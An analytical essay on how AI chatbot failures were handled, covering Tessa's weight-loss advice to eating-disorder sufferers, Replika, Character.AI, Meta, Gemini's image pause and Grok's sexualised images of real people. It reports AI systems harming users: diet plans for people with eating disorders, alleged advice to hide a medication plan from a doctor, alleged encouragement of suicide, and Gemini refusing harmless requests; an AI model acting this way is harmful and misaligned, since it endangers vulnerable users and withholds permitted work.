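In October 2022 Monika Ostroff, who ran an eating-disorder organisation in Massachusetts, sent NEDA screenshots in which Tessa told her to choose "healthy" snacks such as fruit over a bag of chips. This is ordinary nutrition advice, but sorting foods into good and bad can reinforce an eating disorder. The wording soon disappeared from the chatbot.

Rauws said this text was prewritten and had nothing to do with generative AI. Fitzsimmons-Craft said her team hadn't written it. It may have come from elsewhere on Cass's platform. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot for Depression* reports that Tess, the company's general mental health chatbot, had a module called "Depression diet" with eating tips. *Using Psychological Artificial Intelligence (Tess) to Relieve Symptoms of Depression and Anxiety* mentions that a health system had also adapted Tess to support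 weight-management goals in adolescents. Tessa already shared some modules with that platform, so a snack tip could have carried over, though nobody has confirmed this.

The second complaint came in early 2023. According to Rauws, NEDA notified Cass that an answer had fallen outside its guidelines, and the company dealt with it immediately. This time the text came from the generative feature. Rauws wouldn't describe the answer, citing the user's privacy, and Thompson said she didn't know which incident he meant.

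Over Memorial Day weekend in late May, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, tried Tessa. She asked how it supported people with eating disorders, and it was soon advising her to lose one to two pounds a week, eat no more than 2,000 calories a day, and run a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. It also suggested measuring body fat with skin calipers. When Maxwell replied that she had used calipers during her illness, it suggested where to buy them, according to The New York Times' *A Wellness Chatbot Is Offline After Its 'Harmful' Focus on Weight Loss* (2023).

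Psychologist Alexis Conason got similar advice after telling the chatbot that she had an eating disorder and hated her body. Chase deleted her denial once Maxwell produced the screenshots, and NEDA withdrew the whole program "until further notice".

### Why the second correction didn't hold

If Rauws was right that the snack advice was prewritten, deleting it was a reasonable fix because it removed that line for good. But nobody on the research team recognised the text, so a search for similar lines would have been wise.

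Correcting one generated answer was a much weaker fix, because the model could still express the same idea in many other ways. Outsiders don't know what Cass changed, so they can't say whether it tried anything broader. Rauws said Tessa had many guardrails and topic restrictions, but they didn't stop it from giving Maxwell a diet plan.

The advice would also have been hard for an ordinary safety filter to catch, because a "safe daily calorie deficit" is standard advice for many people who want to lose weight but dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. Blocking the whole subject in a general chatbot would stop many harmless conversations, but it would have stopped almost none in Tessa because NEDA's policy already ruled out weight-loss advice. Cass could have switched off generated answers about food, weight and exercise and kept the researchers' scripted sessions on those subjects.

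Better still, Cass could have turned off the generative feature after the early-2023 complaint. A chatbot that its sponsor believed was scripted had just given an unscripted answer, which should have prompted questions about where the answer came from. If NEDA's leaders really were unaware of the feature, they couldn't have asked for its removal, but Cass certainly knew about it.

After the withdrawal, both organisations stressed how rare the fault was. Thompson told VentureBeat that traffic had risen by 600 per cent, that "bad actors" had tried to trick the chatbot, and that it had strayed from its messaging in only 0.1 per cent of more than 25,000 messages. That would be about 25 messages. Rauws gave The New York Times the same percentage.

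The figure is less reassuring than it sounds. Most of Tessa's messages were presumably scripted, so a rate for all messages is weak evidence about the generative feature, and weaker still about its answers to questions on weight. Maxwell's opening question wasn't a trick, and Conason reproduced the fault quickly. Thompson also said NEDA had seen nothing like it among 5,289 users, but this is informative only if someone was still reading the transcripts.

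### Could NEDA have gone back to the script?

An alternative to withdrawing Tessa might have been to restore the original program, which the researchers had written, tested and spent months correcting. It is unclear whether Cass could still run that program in May 2023. According to Futurism, the company had added generative AI to all of its products, and it provided Tessa to NEDA free of charge, so NEDA may have had little power to demand a special version.

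NEDA was right to take everything down first. The old version had missed alarming answers, such as the plan not to eat. If the snack advice was prewritten, the scripted replies in use by October 2022 also already included text that the researchers disowned. Restoring the old version the same day would have meant trusting Cass's description of the product when NEDA had just learned that its own description was wrong.

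The case for a permanent withdrawal is much weaker. Once the researchers had checked every remaining reply against their original script, NEDA could have offered the course again to the at-risk women they designed it for, and referred people who were already ill to services staffed by people. The check would probably have needed only a few weeks, since the transcript reviews took at most 60 hours.

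NEDA instead set a condition that would be hard to meet. Thompson told VentureBeat that it would "not relaunch until we have everything ironed out", and gave no date. Taken literally, this would keep a generative chatbot offline indefinitely, because nobody can promise that it has no faults left. With a scripted chatbot, reviewers could at least read every reply.

Later work suggests that the scripted approach remained useful. *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* (Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a different rule-based chatbot for people waiting for eating-disorder treatment. In May 2026, TrialX's *Adolescent Chatbot* listed a Washington University trial by Tessa's developers, which was recruiting 13- to 17-year-olds for an adapted version of their existing prevention chatbot. The trial excludes teenagers who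 already have an eating disorder.

### What people lost

NEDA was also closing its human helpline, so withdrawing Tessa left a larger gap than it would have a year earlier. Nearly 70,000 people had used the helpline in the previous year, according to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*. NEDA told its staff on 31 March 2023 that they would lose their jobs, four days after they formally notified it of their union. The charity said the union had nothing to do with the decision, and cited long waits, legal liability and rising numbers of callers in crisis. The helpline couldn't respond immediately to 46 per cent of first contacts, and replies to messages could take 6 to 11 days.

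NEDA later denied that it had meant Tessa to replace the helpline. But in a recording NPR obtained, NEDA's board chair told staff that the helpline would wind down with "a transition to Tessa", expected around 1 June. Callers could easily have concluded that the chatbot would replace the helpline.

Tessa was never a good substitute for the helpline. Fitzsimmons-Craft described it as a tool for learning strategies, without the listening ear that a helpline offers. About 5,000 people had used it in the 15 months before the holiday weekend, or roughly 4,000 a year, about 6 per cent of the helpline's annual total. NEDA's closure of the helpline accounted for nearly all of the human support lost that spring, and keeping Tessa online would have replaced very little of that support.

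Taking Tessa down still deprived at-risk women of a course they might have completed. In the earlier example, 90 per cent of women stay free of a disorder for six months without the chatbot and 95 per cent with it, so about five of every hundred who missed the course would develop a disorder it would have prevented. The real number could be much lower, since ordinary website visitors may finish the course less often than trial participants. They would also have been using the upgraded version, whose benefits nobody had tested.

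Keeping Tessa online risked encouraging a potentially fatal illness. The National Alliance for Eating Disorders, which ran its own helpline, heard from callers who were very upset by their conversations with Tessa. Without Tessa, NEDA still offered a screening tool and a directory of resources, and it referred people in crisis to a text line. These were an acceptable substitute for Tessa's course for a few weeks, but they did much less to replace the trained volunteers, many of whom had recovered from eating disorders themselves.

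It would have been better for NEDA to withdraw the chatbot and keep some of the helpline open until it had a working replacement. Money, staffing and liability may have made this difficult, but the charity itself had chosen when to close the helpline.

### Yara AI and ChatGPT

Yara AI, a therapy chatbot, closed in November 2025 without a public failure like Tessa's. Its co-founder Joe Braidwood decided that it was too dangerous (Lazzaro, 2025, *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down*). The company had tried to train the chatbot on the insights of mental health experts. Braidwood concluded that AI becomes dangerous, "not just inadequate", when someone in crisis or with deep trauma reaches out (Behavioral Health Business, 2025, *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns*).

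NEDA had a harmful answer to investigate and a scripted course it might have saved. Braidwood was worried about a group of users whom a therapy app can't easily keep out, since people don't always reveal a crisis in their first message. If he was right about the danger, closing the service was the only dependable response. The closure also took the app away from people with milder problems, some of whom will probably turn to a general chatbot that no therapist helped design.

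OpenAI kept ChatGPT available for medical questions and relied on improving its answers. By early 2026 it also had a dedicated product, ChatGPT Health. Gesund.at's *ChatGPT Health* (2026) reports that the first independent safety analysis found the product was not always reliable with emergencies or suicidal thoughts. Withdrawing every medical answer would affect far more people than withdrawing Tessa did, and many of them only want to understand a diagnosis or a leaflet.

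A lawsuit from October 2026 illustrates how a fix can miss part of a problem. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. *אל תספרי לרופא* (גואטה, 2026) reports that they also say it told her to hide the plan from her doctor and to continue after seizures began. OpenAI responded that newer versions are better at recognising situations that need urgent attention.

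That improvement could help someone who is already having seizures, but by the parents' account, the dangerous advice began earlier, with a request that may not have looked urgent. It would be more useful to stop ChatGPT from planning changes to prescribed doses without a doctor, while still letting it explain what a drug does and why stopping suddenly is risky. This would block some reasonable requests, but far fewer than a ban on all discussion of medicine.

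Other plaintiffs describe similar advice. David Rosenthal alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications and doses and reassured him when he ignored his doctor, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*. A Florida lawsuit accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence and of failing to protect people who seek health advice, CBS News reported in *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. OpenAI could address the second claim by improving its safeguards. If a court accepted the licensing claim, better answers might not be enough, and OpenAI would have a strong reason to stop ChatGPT from giving individual medical advice.

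## Companion chatbots: Replika in 2023 and Character.AI in 2025

A companion chatbot plays a friend, partner or mentor, and people may talk to the same one for months or years. Replika, made by the San Francisco company Luka, gives each user a companion that adapts to them. Character.AI offers many characters, and anyone can create one. In February 2023 Luka stopped Replika from engaging in erotic roleplay, and in November 2025 Character.AI ended open-ended chat for users under 18. Many users of companion chatbots lost what they regarded as a relationship, rather than a short course like the one Tessa offered, so the withdrawal itself could harm them.

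### An Italian order about children

On 2 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Replika's developer, Luka, to stop processing the personal data of users in Italy. Press reports had described risks to minors and emotionally vulnerable people, according to Allen & Overy's *Garante restricts personal data processing by an AI chatbot*. The regulator also objected that Luka didn't check ages. Replika asked new users only for a name, an email address and their gender, and didn't block people who said they were underage, according to Silicon UK's *Italian Regulator Bans AI Chatbot Replika Over Data Concerns*. Luka had 20 days to report what it had done in response, and risked a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

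Luka strengthened its age checks and removed erotic roleplay, a paid feature, for users worldwide without warning. Companions that had gone along with sexual conversations now replied "let's change the subject". *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes users who didn't know why this had happened or how long it would last. Moderators of Replika's Reddit forums posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

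On 24 March, seven weeks after the order, Luka let people who had signed up before 1 February restore their old companions, erotic roleplay included. Its chief executive said the only way to make up for the loss was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were".

The removal was poorly targeted. The regulator was worried about children in Italy, but the feature required a subscription, so most of the people who lost it were presumably adults, and most lived outside Italy. Restoring it only for accounts opened earlier was a sensible way to spare people who already had a relationship with their chatbot without encouraging new ones. But sign-up date is a poor guide to age. Luka had no age checks until 2 February 2023, so the accounts that regained the feature had been opened without them.

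Luka could still have checked those users afterwards, but the checks it introduced didn't satisfy the regulator. The Garante announced a fine in April 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data protection authority ruled on investigation into Replika*. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, put the amount at €5 million and reported that Replika's age verification, the problem that had prompted the shutoff two years earlier, was still deficient in several respects.

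### What Replika's users wrote

De Freitas and colleagues first surveyed 101 Replika users from Reddit forums, who rated their relationship with the chatbot as closer than one with a close friend but less close than one with a close family member. Another 120 users rated how much they would mourn the permanent loss of various things. On a 100-point scale, Replika scored 64, a favourite brand 47 and a pet 75. Both surveys recruited from Replika's online communities, so they describe devoted users.

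To study the removal, the researchers collected 12,793 posts that 3,784 users wrote in Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. They split the posts at 3 February and used language models to label each post's tone and main emotion. They also searched for phrases that suggested mental health problems, such as "PTSD" and "I feel alone".

| Measure | Before the removal | After the removal |
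|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Posts with mental health phrases | 4 (0.13 per cent) | 63 (0.65 per cent) |
| Posts mentioning refunds | 3 (0.10 per cent) | 321 (3.30 per cent) |

A seasonal slump can't explain the change, because the share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points in 2023 but fell by 1 point over the same weeks of 2022. Users also don't react this way to every update. The negative share fell by 4 points after Luka introduced a feature called "Ask Replika" that June.

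These effects are very large in standardised terms. The difference between 2023 and 2022 was 1.84 standard deviations, and researchers conventionally call anything above 0.8 large. The standard deviation here measures how much the forum's tone varied from day to day, not how much users differed from one another. The figure therefore shows that the forum's mood changed far more than it normally did, but not how much a typical user suffered.

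Sadness was the emotion the software detected most often after the removal, although its lead over anger, fear and surprise could have been due to chance. To check the labels, two of the researchers read 100 posts that the software had marked as sad. They found explicit sadness in only 65, so the software labelled too many posts as sad. Writers connected their sadness with changes to their Replika in 60 posts, and with losing their Replika altogether in 40.

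The mental health figures are less solid. The share of posts with such phrases rose fivefold, and their number rose from about one every eight days to more than two a day, but the baseline was only four posts. When the researchers read 100 posts on serious mental health problems such as depression, only 34 explicitly described the writer's own struggles, and 32 blamed changes to Replika. At least a few dozen people said publicly that the update had harmed their mental health, but the posts don't show what share of Replika's users, 2.5 million by the paper's count, were harmed.

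People with a complaint are more likely to post on a forum than people without one. The number of posts also quadrupled after the update, so the later posts may have come from different people. The study doesn't show whether somebody who wrote "I want to die" was already ill, or how they were a month later. The forum remained unusually negative on all but one day until the data ended on 28 February, so the reaction may have lasted longer than the "nearly a month" that the paper reports. Luka restored the feature after that date, so the data can't show whether restoring it helped.

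De Freitas and colleagues tested whether being able to restore a companion's old version would help users. In an experiment, they asked 320 users of various companion apps to imagine that an update had made their companion cold and uninterested. Expected mourning averaged 51 points out of 100 without an option to return to the old version and 39 with one. People who imagined an update that changed nothing averaged 8. The option to revert therefore seems to help, but it doesn't undo the loss. The participants were reacting to an imagined event, and most regarded their companion as a friend and had no subscription. People who had actually lost a companion they regarded as a partner might react differently.

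*Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (Ru, 2026) summarises a larger analysis that De Freitas and colleagues published the same year. The analysis covered 54,861 posts and seven surveys with 1,452 people, and included the launch of GPT-5 as well as the Replika update. Users again wrote about loss and wanted the old version back.

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compiles 30 cases in which a company changed or ended a companion chatbot. It analyses about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from the 90 days before and 14 days after 19 of these changes, adjusting for trends in three unaffected forums. On average, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10 per cent after a change. The odds of suicidal expression rose by 11.5 per cent, though the 95 per cent interval just includes no change.

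Some changes removed something users needed to continue their relationship with the chatbot, such as a particular model or romantic conversation. The odds of suicidal expression in posts rose about 1.46 times as much after those changes as after others. Software classified the posts, so the figure describes changes in what the community wrote and doesn't measure how many people were ill.

This research is still new. Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, screened 977 records and found 14 studies that met their criteria. They tentatively conclude that losing a companion chatbot may resemble a breakup. That seems fair for strongly attached users, but there is little evidence about people who used these apps casually.

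### Character.AI's narrower measures

In October 2024 the family of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had died by suicide, sued Character.AI for wrongful death. He had formed sexual relationships with chatbots on the app, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. His mother says the chatbots pushed him to kill himself. By October 2025 several lawsuits accused the company of endangering children, Fortune (2025) reported. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle lawsuits over suicides and mental health crises, according to a headline in The American Bazaar.

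Character.AI began with targeted fixes. On the day of the Setzer lawsuit, it introduced changes meant to stop minors from having sexual conversations with its characters. It also created a separate version for teenagers that restricted romantic, mature and other sensitive interactions. It later added warnings and activity reports for parents.

These measures dealt mainly with what the characters could write. A teenager could still spend hours each day confiding in a character, and a filter for sexual content won't detect growing dependence in a conversation about school. Parents might notice the hours in a report, but only if they knew about the account and read the report.

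It is unclear whether the teenage version made its users any safer. Character.AI evidently stopped relying on it, but the company was also facing lawsuits and pressure from regulators, and a complete ban is easier to defend in court than a filter that sometimes fails. The ban alone isn't good evidence that the narrower measures had failed.

### The end of open-ended chat

On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Until then they could chat for two hours a day, a limit the company planned to lower over the following weeks. Users it identified as minors would move to the existing teenage version, which would close on the same date, according to Newser's *Chatbot's 'Very, Very Bold' Move* (2025).

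To identify minors, Character.AI built a model that estimated users' ages from their interactions and other data. One signal was the type of character they chose, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. The company combined the model with tools from outside firms such as Persona. TechBriefly's *Character.AI to end chatbot access for users under 18* (2025) reported that the company could ask for a facial scan or government identification if those methods weren't enough to establish a user's age.

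Teenagers could still read their old chats and make images, and the company promised tools for creating videos, stories and streams. These were a decent substitute for teenagers who had used Character.AI to invent stories, but did little for those who had used it to talk about a bad day.

There is little evidence on what happened to these users. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, studied posts from five Reddit forums about the loss of AI companions. They call the ban "much-needed" but report that several users experienced it as "absolute hell". They read about 800 posts closely to understand how people made sense of a loss, so their study can't show how common that reaction was. Reddit also doesn't reliably show which users are under 18.

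Do and colleagues include Character.AI's restrictions on minors in their list of 30 changes, but they combine results from many platforms and give no separate estimate for these teenagers. Neither team followed individuals. Some teenagers may have spent more time with friends, while others may have moved to an app with weaker safeguards or got past the age check. The ban could have done a lot of good or little, depending on how many teenagers responded in each way.

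### Meta's pause

In October 2025 Meta announced a narrower measure, controls that would let parents turn off their children's chats with its AI characters, block particular characters and see what subjects came up, Fortune (2025) reported. On 23 January 2026, before releasing those controls, Meta said that teenagers would lose access to the characters altogether "in the coming weeks". The pause applied worldwide to anyone who had given a minor's date of birth and to people whom Meta's age prediction software flagged as likely teenagers.

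WTOP's *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters* noted that a trial over the harm Meta's apps do to children was due to begin in Los Angeles the following week. Meta didn't announce a new fault in the characters that day, so the trial may well have influenced the timing of the pause.

Meta described the pause as temporary. Diallo (2026) reports in *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters* that the characters would return with parental controls and would stick to subjects such as education, sport and hobbies. O'Brien and colleagues recommend this sequence, in which a company contains the problem first and then repairs it. But Meta gave no date for restoring access, promising only to do so when "the updated experience is ready".

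Teenagers kept access to Meta's general AI assistant, which was a much better fallback for homework help than Character.AI's video tools. That access may also have preserved some of the risk, because people use general assistants for companionship too, and Do and colleagues count Meta's among those that can serve as companions.

### Stopping at once or in stages

If open-ended chat is too dangerous for minors, it's hard to justify offering it for another 27 days. A daily limit of two hours still leaves time for a harmful conversation, and advance notice gives determined users a chance to find another app. A slow ending may also prolong the distress.

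One finding in *"Death" of a Chatbot* is a better argument for a clear end date than for a sudden stop. People who thought a change was reversible kept trying to repair their companion, sometimes for a long time, and one of them described the cycle as an addiction. People who regarded the loss as final were more likely to reflect on it and move on. Replika's users lost erotic roleplay overnight without knowing whether it would return, while Character.AI's teenage users lost chat gradually but knew the last possible day.

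The argument for stages depends on what people can do with the extra time. Do and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which a warning before the end of an immersive AI interaction reduced feelings of loss, especially among strongly attached users. Users of the companion app Soulmate had about a week's notice before it closed in 2023, so they could say goodbye. Jaime Banks, a researcher who interviewed them, told Scientific American that she still found "the expression of deep grief".

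Practical help seems to matter more than notice. Do and colleagues counted measures such as letting people export their conversations, keep an older model for a while, or find mental health support. The odds that a post expressed loneliness rose about 1.49 times as much after changes without such help as after changes with it. Poor communication made no clear difference at first, but depressive language increased more over the following two weeks when changes were poorly communicated. The comparison for practical help is shaky because only 8 of the 30 changes came with it, and companies that offer it may be more careful in other ways.

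None of this evidence compares a gradual reduction with a sudden stop. *Disrupted Companionship* models each change as starting on a single date, so it can't separate the effects of an announcement, a shrinking time limit and the final cutoff.

It also covers only 14 days after each change, which is too short to tell whether people end up better off. The student users in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* reported less anxiety and a feeling of support from Replika, but Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a two-year study that found more signs of distress in the language of Replika users. Lonely people may be drawn to the app in the first place, so neither result shows whether Replika helps or harms its users. But if long use does make some people lonelier, they could end up better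 off after a withdrawal, even with a few bad weeks at first.

The best approach is probably to handle dangerous content separately from the user's relationship with the chatbot. A company should block sexual conversations with children and messages that encourage suicide the same day. It can then wind down ordinary conversation over a few weeks, with a fixed end date and help for people who struggle. Character.AI came fairly close to this by moving the minors it identified to the restricted version first. But the company had already decided that this version wasn't good enough, so any teenager who showed signs of crisis during those weeks needed a person to talk to rather than a shorter session.

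Luka had very little reason to end erotic roleplay suddenly for Replika's adult subscribers. It urgently needed to keep children out, but it could have suspended the feature only for users whose age it hadn't verified.

Companies could also plan in advance for how users' relationships with companions will end. Unlike Tessa's course, which finished after eight conversations, a companion has no natural endpoint. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists this among the features that may hurt users, along with the risk that the company will discontinue the product. Its account is speculative, but the two problems clearly make each other worse, since people have more to lose when the relationship has no set end.

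### A group or a topic

Luka removed sexual content from Replika, while Character.AI excluded children. On the evidence here, excluding children was better aimed, because both companies' main problem was children using a product that wasn't safe for them. Luka's change deprived adults of something they had paid for, and a child could still become dependent on a companion that never mentioned sex.

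Excluding a group still blocks many harmless conversations. Character.AI's age limit also applied to 17-year-olds who were writing fantasy stories with friends. More than 70 per cent of American teenagers had used AI companions and half used them regularly, according to a Common Sense Media study that Fortune cited in October 2025. Presumably only a small minority came to serious harm. An age limit also does not protect vulnerable adults, whom the Garante had mentioned in 2023. Isolated 19-year-olds, for example, kept full access to Character.AI.

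The effect of a ban on minors depends on how well the company can tell users' ages. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an app has 900,000 adult users and 100,000 minors, and that its age model correctly flags 90 per cent of the minors but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the adults. The company would shut out 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults, so a third of the people excluded would be adults, while 10,000 minors would keep their access. When minors are a small share of users, even a fairly accurate model excludes many adults.

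An adult can correct the mistake with a facial scan or an identity document, but some won't want to give either to a company that already stores their most private conversations. Those who refuse lose their companion even though they are adults.

Meta's planned characters would combine the two approaches by limiting teenagers to a few subjects without changing the characters for adults. This would preserve more harmless use than a complete ban. However, Character.AI's version for teenagers was also restricted, and a lonely teenager can still end up talking every night to a character that only discusses sport. Before reopening access, Meta would need to test how attached teenagers become over weeks of use, as well as whether the characters stay on the permitted subjects.

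## Images of people: Gemini's pause in 2024 and Grok's partial limits in 2026

In February 2024 Google's chatbot Gemini generated historically absurd pictures of people, and Google stopped it from generating any images of people. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X got the chatbot Grok to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. This did far more harm than Gemini's failure, but xAI, which made Grok and owned X, responded more narrowly. It kept image generation running and added limits one at a time, mostly on X.

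### Gemini's wrong history

Google added image generation to Gemini at the start of February 2024, using its Imagen 2 model. Within three weeks, users were sharing pictures of Black Founding Fathers, a female pope and a dark-skinned German soldier of the Nazi era, according to NPR's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"*. Gemini also refused many requests for pictures of white people. Axios' *Google pauses AI image generation after diversity controversies* adds that Gemini drew gay couples when users asked for straight ones.

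Google named two causes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, a post by senior vice president Raghavan (2024). The company had tuned the feature to show a range of people, which may well be what someone asking for football players wants. But the tuning didn't account for requests where a range was clearly wrong, such as one for the signing of the Declaration of Independence. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended, so it mistook harmless requests for sensitive ones and refused them.

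The first fault came from Google's attempt to correct an older one, the bias that image generators learn from their training data. Most people in those pictures are white and most doctors are men, and without correction the generators reproduce those patterns. Axios recalls a decade of similar embarrassments, including generators that drew only white men as chief executives and Google Photos software that classified Black people as gorillas. Google's correction was reasonable when a request was vague, but it gave absurd results when the request was specific. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called it a well-intended feature that Google had applied "too bluntly", according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Google DeepMind CEO pledges Gemini will be back ‘in a few weeks’* (2024).

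The over-caution may also have come from tuning. Raghavan wrote that Google had tuned Gemini to avoid violent images, sexual images and depictions of real people, all of which had caused trouble for earlier image generators. He didn't link this tuning to the refusals in his post.

### A few weeks that became six months

Google admitted on Wednesday 21 February 2024 that Gemini was "missing the mark". The next day it stopped Gemini from generating images of people (Android Central, *Google's Gemini AI image generation plans to return 'in a few weeks'*, 2024). This was a domain-wide shutoff, and Google soon used another in Gemini for questions about elections.

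A spokesman promised an improved version "soon", according to Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures*. On 26 February, Hassabis said he hoped to have the feature back in the "next couple of weeks, few weeks", according to Reuters' *Google aims to relaunch Gemini AI image tool in a few weeks* (2024). Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, also gave a timescale of weeks in a memo to staff, but he promised structural changes, a better launch process and more thorough testing too, which tend to take longer. Co-founder Sergey Brin thought the failure was mostly due to a lack of thorough testing, according to Fortune (2024).

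Google brought back pictures of people in late August, six months after the pause. Its *New in Gemini* announced them for paying subscribers and business customers, starting in English, along with a new model, Imagen 3. Gemini would not draw photorealistic, identifiable individuals, minors, or excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes. Google said it had improved its test sets and had people deliberately try to provoke failures, but it gave no results, so outsiders couldn't tell how often the new version still got history wrong.

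Free users waited longer, and in October 2024 they still couldn't make pictures of people without a $19.99-a-month subscription, according to PetaPixel's *Google’s Powerful AI Image Generator is Now Available on Gemini* (2024). Li reports in *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users* that some of them got the feature back a few weeks after the stable launch of Gemini 2.0 Flash. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in February* (2025) dates the general release of Gemini 2.0 to February 2025, so the pause lasted about a year for free users.

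Google's shutoff was sensible for the first few weeks. Hardly anyone could have come to depend on a three-week-old feature, and other companies' image generators were good substitutes. Blocking only historical requests would have left the unwarranted refusals in place. But the pictures had offended and misinformed people without doing much lasting damage, which is a weak reason to keep the feature off for six months or a year. Google could probably have reopened ordinary modern scenes well before historical ones.

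When Gemini's images of people returned, some of the new restrictions had nothing to do with the fault that had caused the pause. Gemini could no longer draw children, though nobody had complained that it did, and that ban rules out most illustrations for a picture book. Google seems to have used the pause to guard against other kinds of abuse, including the kind that Grok was used for two years later.

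### How many images Grok made

X users can mention Grok's public account under someone else's post and ask it to alter the photograph there, and it posts the result as a public reply. In August 2025, xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" for adult content on Grok's website, and over the following months users increasingly asked the account on X to undress people, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026).

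The requests rose sharply after 31 December, when Elon Musk, who controls both companies, posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. The account published more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before, The New York Times reported (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*).

Several researchers and organisations estimated how many of these images were sexualised. Bouchaud (2026) made the earliest count in *Grok Unleashed*, for the European non-profit AI Forensics. Genevieve Oh, who studies deepfakes, followed with an hourly rate, first published in Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). The Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, also made their own estimates. The CCDH's figures appear in The Decoder's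 *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

| Count | Images and method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January, sorted by a Google AI model, with 100 checked by hand | 53 per cent showed people in minimal attire; 2 per cent showed people who looked 18 or younger |
| Oh | The account's images over 24 hours in early January | About 6,700 suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, 85 per cent of the output |
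| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January; one AI model looked for women and another for sexual content, with a selection checked by hand | At least 41 per cent, or 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days |
| CCDH | Random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January, sorted with the help of AI | 65 per cent, or about 3 million images in 11 days, including some 23,000 of children |

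Much of the difference between the estimates comes from their definitions. The Times counted only women and aimed for a conservative figure, while the CCDH included men and children and treated any picture of a person in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. Oh's figures imply roughly 190,000 images a day, less than half the Times' daily average of about 490,000, so Oh may have counted only some of the images. The CCDH's estimate for children is based on 101 images in its sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and software can easily misjudge a teenager's age.

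None of these counts measured consent, and some users will have edited pictures of themselves, though most probably didn't. Bouchaud found that 97.5 per cent of people who mentioned Grok in a reply were replying to somebody else's post, although this figure covers all requests, only about a quarter of which were for images. In some cases, a teenager had posted her own picture with an innocent request, and strangers replied asking for sexual versions.

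### Paying users first, then a rule about clothing

On 28 December Grok's account posted an apology for sexualised images of two young girls. On 3 January Musk warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it, but neither the apology nor the warning changed the software's behaviour.

xAI imposed the first limit on 9 January, restricting image generation and editing through the account to paying subscribers. Subscribers have a payment card on file, which in theory makes abusers easier to identify. Henry Ajder, a deepfake expert, objected that people can give false details and that identifying them afterwards doesn't stop the image from being made (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*). The British prime minister's spokesperson said the change made unlawful images "a premium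 service". Ashley St. Clair, a commentator who has a child with Musk and was herself a target, said many of the accounts involved were already verified.

The limit reduced the number of images. According to AI Forensics, verified users had made 22 per cent of them before it took effect, so if those users carried on as before, the total fell by up to 78 per cent. But harmless images presumably fell by about as much as harmful ones, since having a subscription doesn't affect what people ask for. xAI therefore blocked most of the legitimate use, while anyone willing to pay could still make harmful images.

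The limit of 14 January was much more targeted. X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that X also said it would stop users from generating pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear in countries where that is illegal. This block depends on where the user is, so it does not protect a woman in Britain from a user in a country without such a law.

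The fix mostly worked on Grok's public account. AI Forensics found that the share of images with people in minimal attire fell from around half to below 10 per cent by 13 and 14 January. X announced its rule late on the 14th, so it had probably begun filtering before then, and some of the decline may reflect a change in who could still request images. Conger and colleagues found that the account then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

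### The routes that xAI left open

People could also reach Grok's image tools through an "Edit image" button on X, the Grok website and the Grok app. All three still let free users edit images on the morning of 15 January, according to the Associated Press report *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (Kurtenbach, 2026). So the limit to paying users, then almost a week old, didn't apply to these routes either. A free account in California could still produce pictures of people in bikinis.

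The country block applied in Britain, among other places, but reporters at The Verge could still undress images of real women there through X's own website and apps, according to TechSpot (2026). Bouchaud told Wired that Grok's website still produced photorealistic nudity that Grok on X did not (quoted in Matthews, 2026).

AI Forensics also looked at 2,000 users' conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. The group didn't explain how it chose this sample, so the finding can't be generalized to all Grok users. Some images appeared to show minors, and the group reported them to French regulators.

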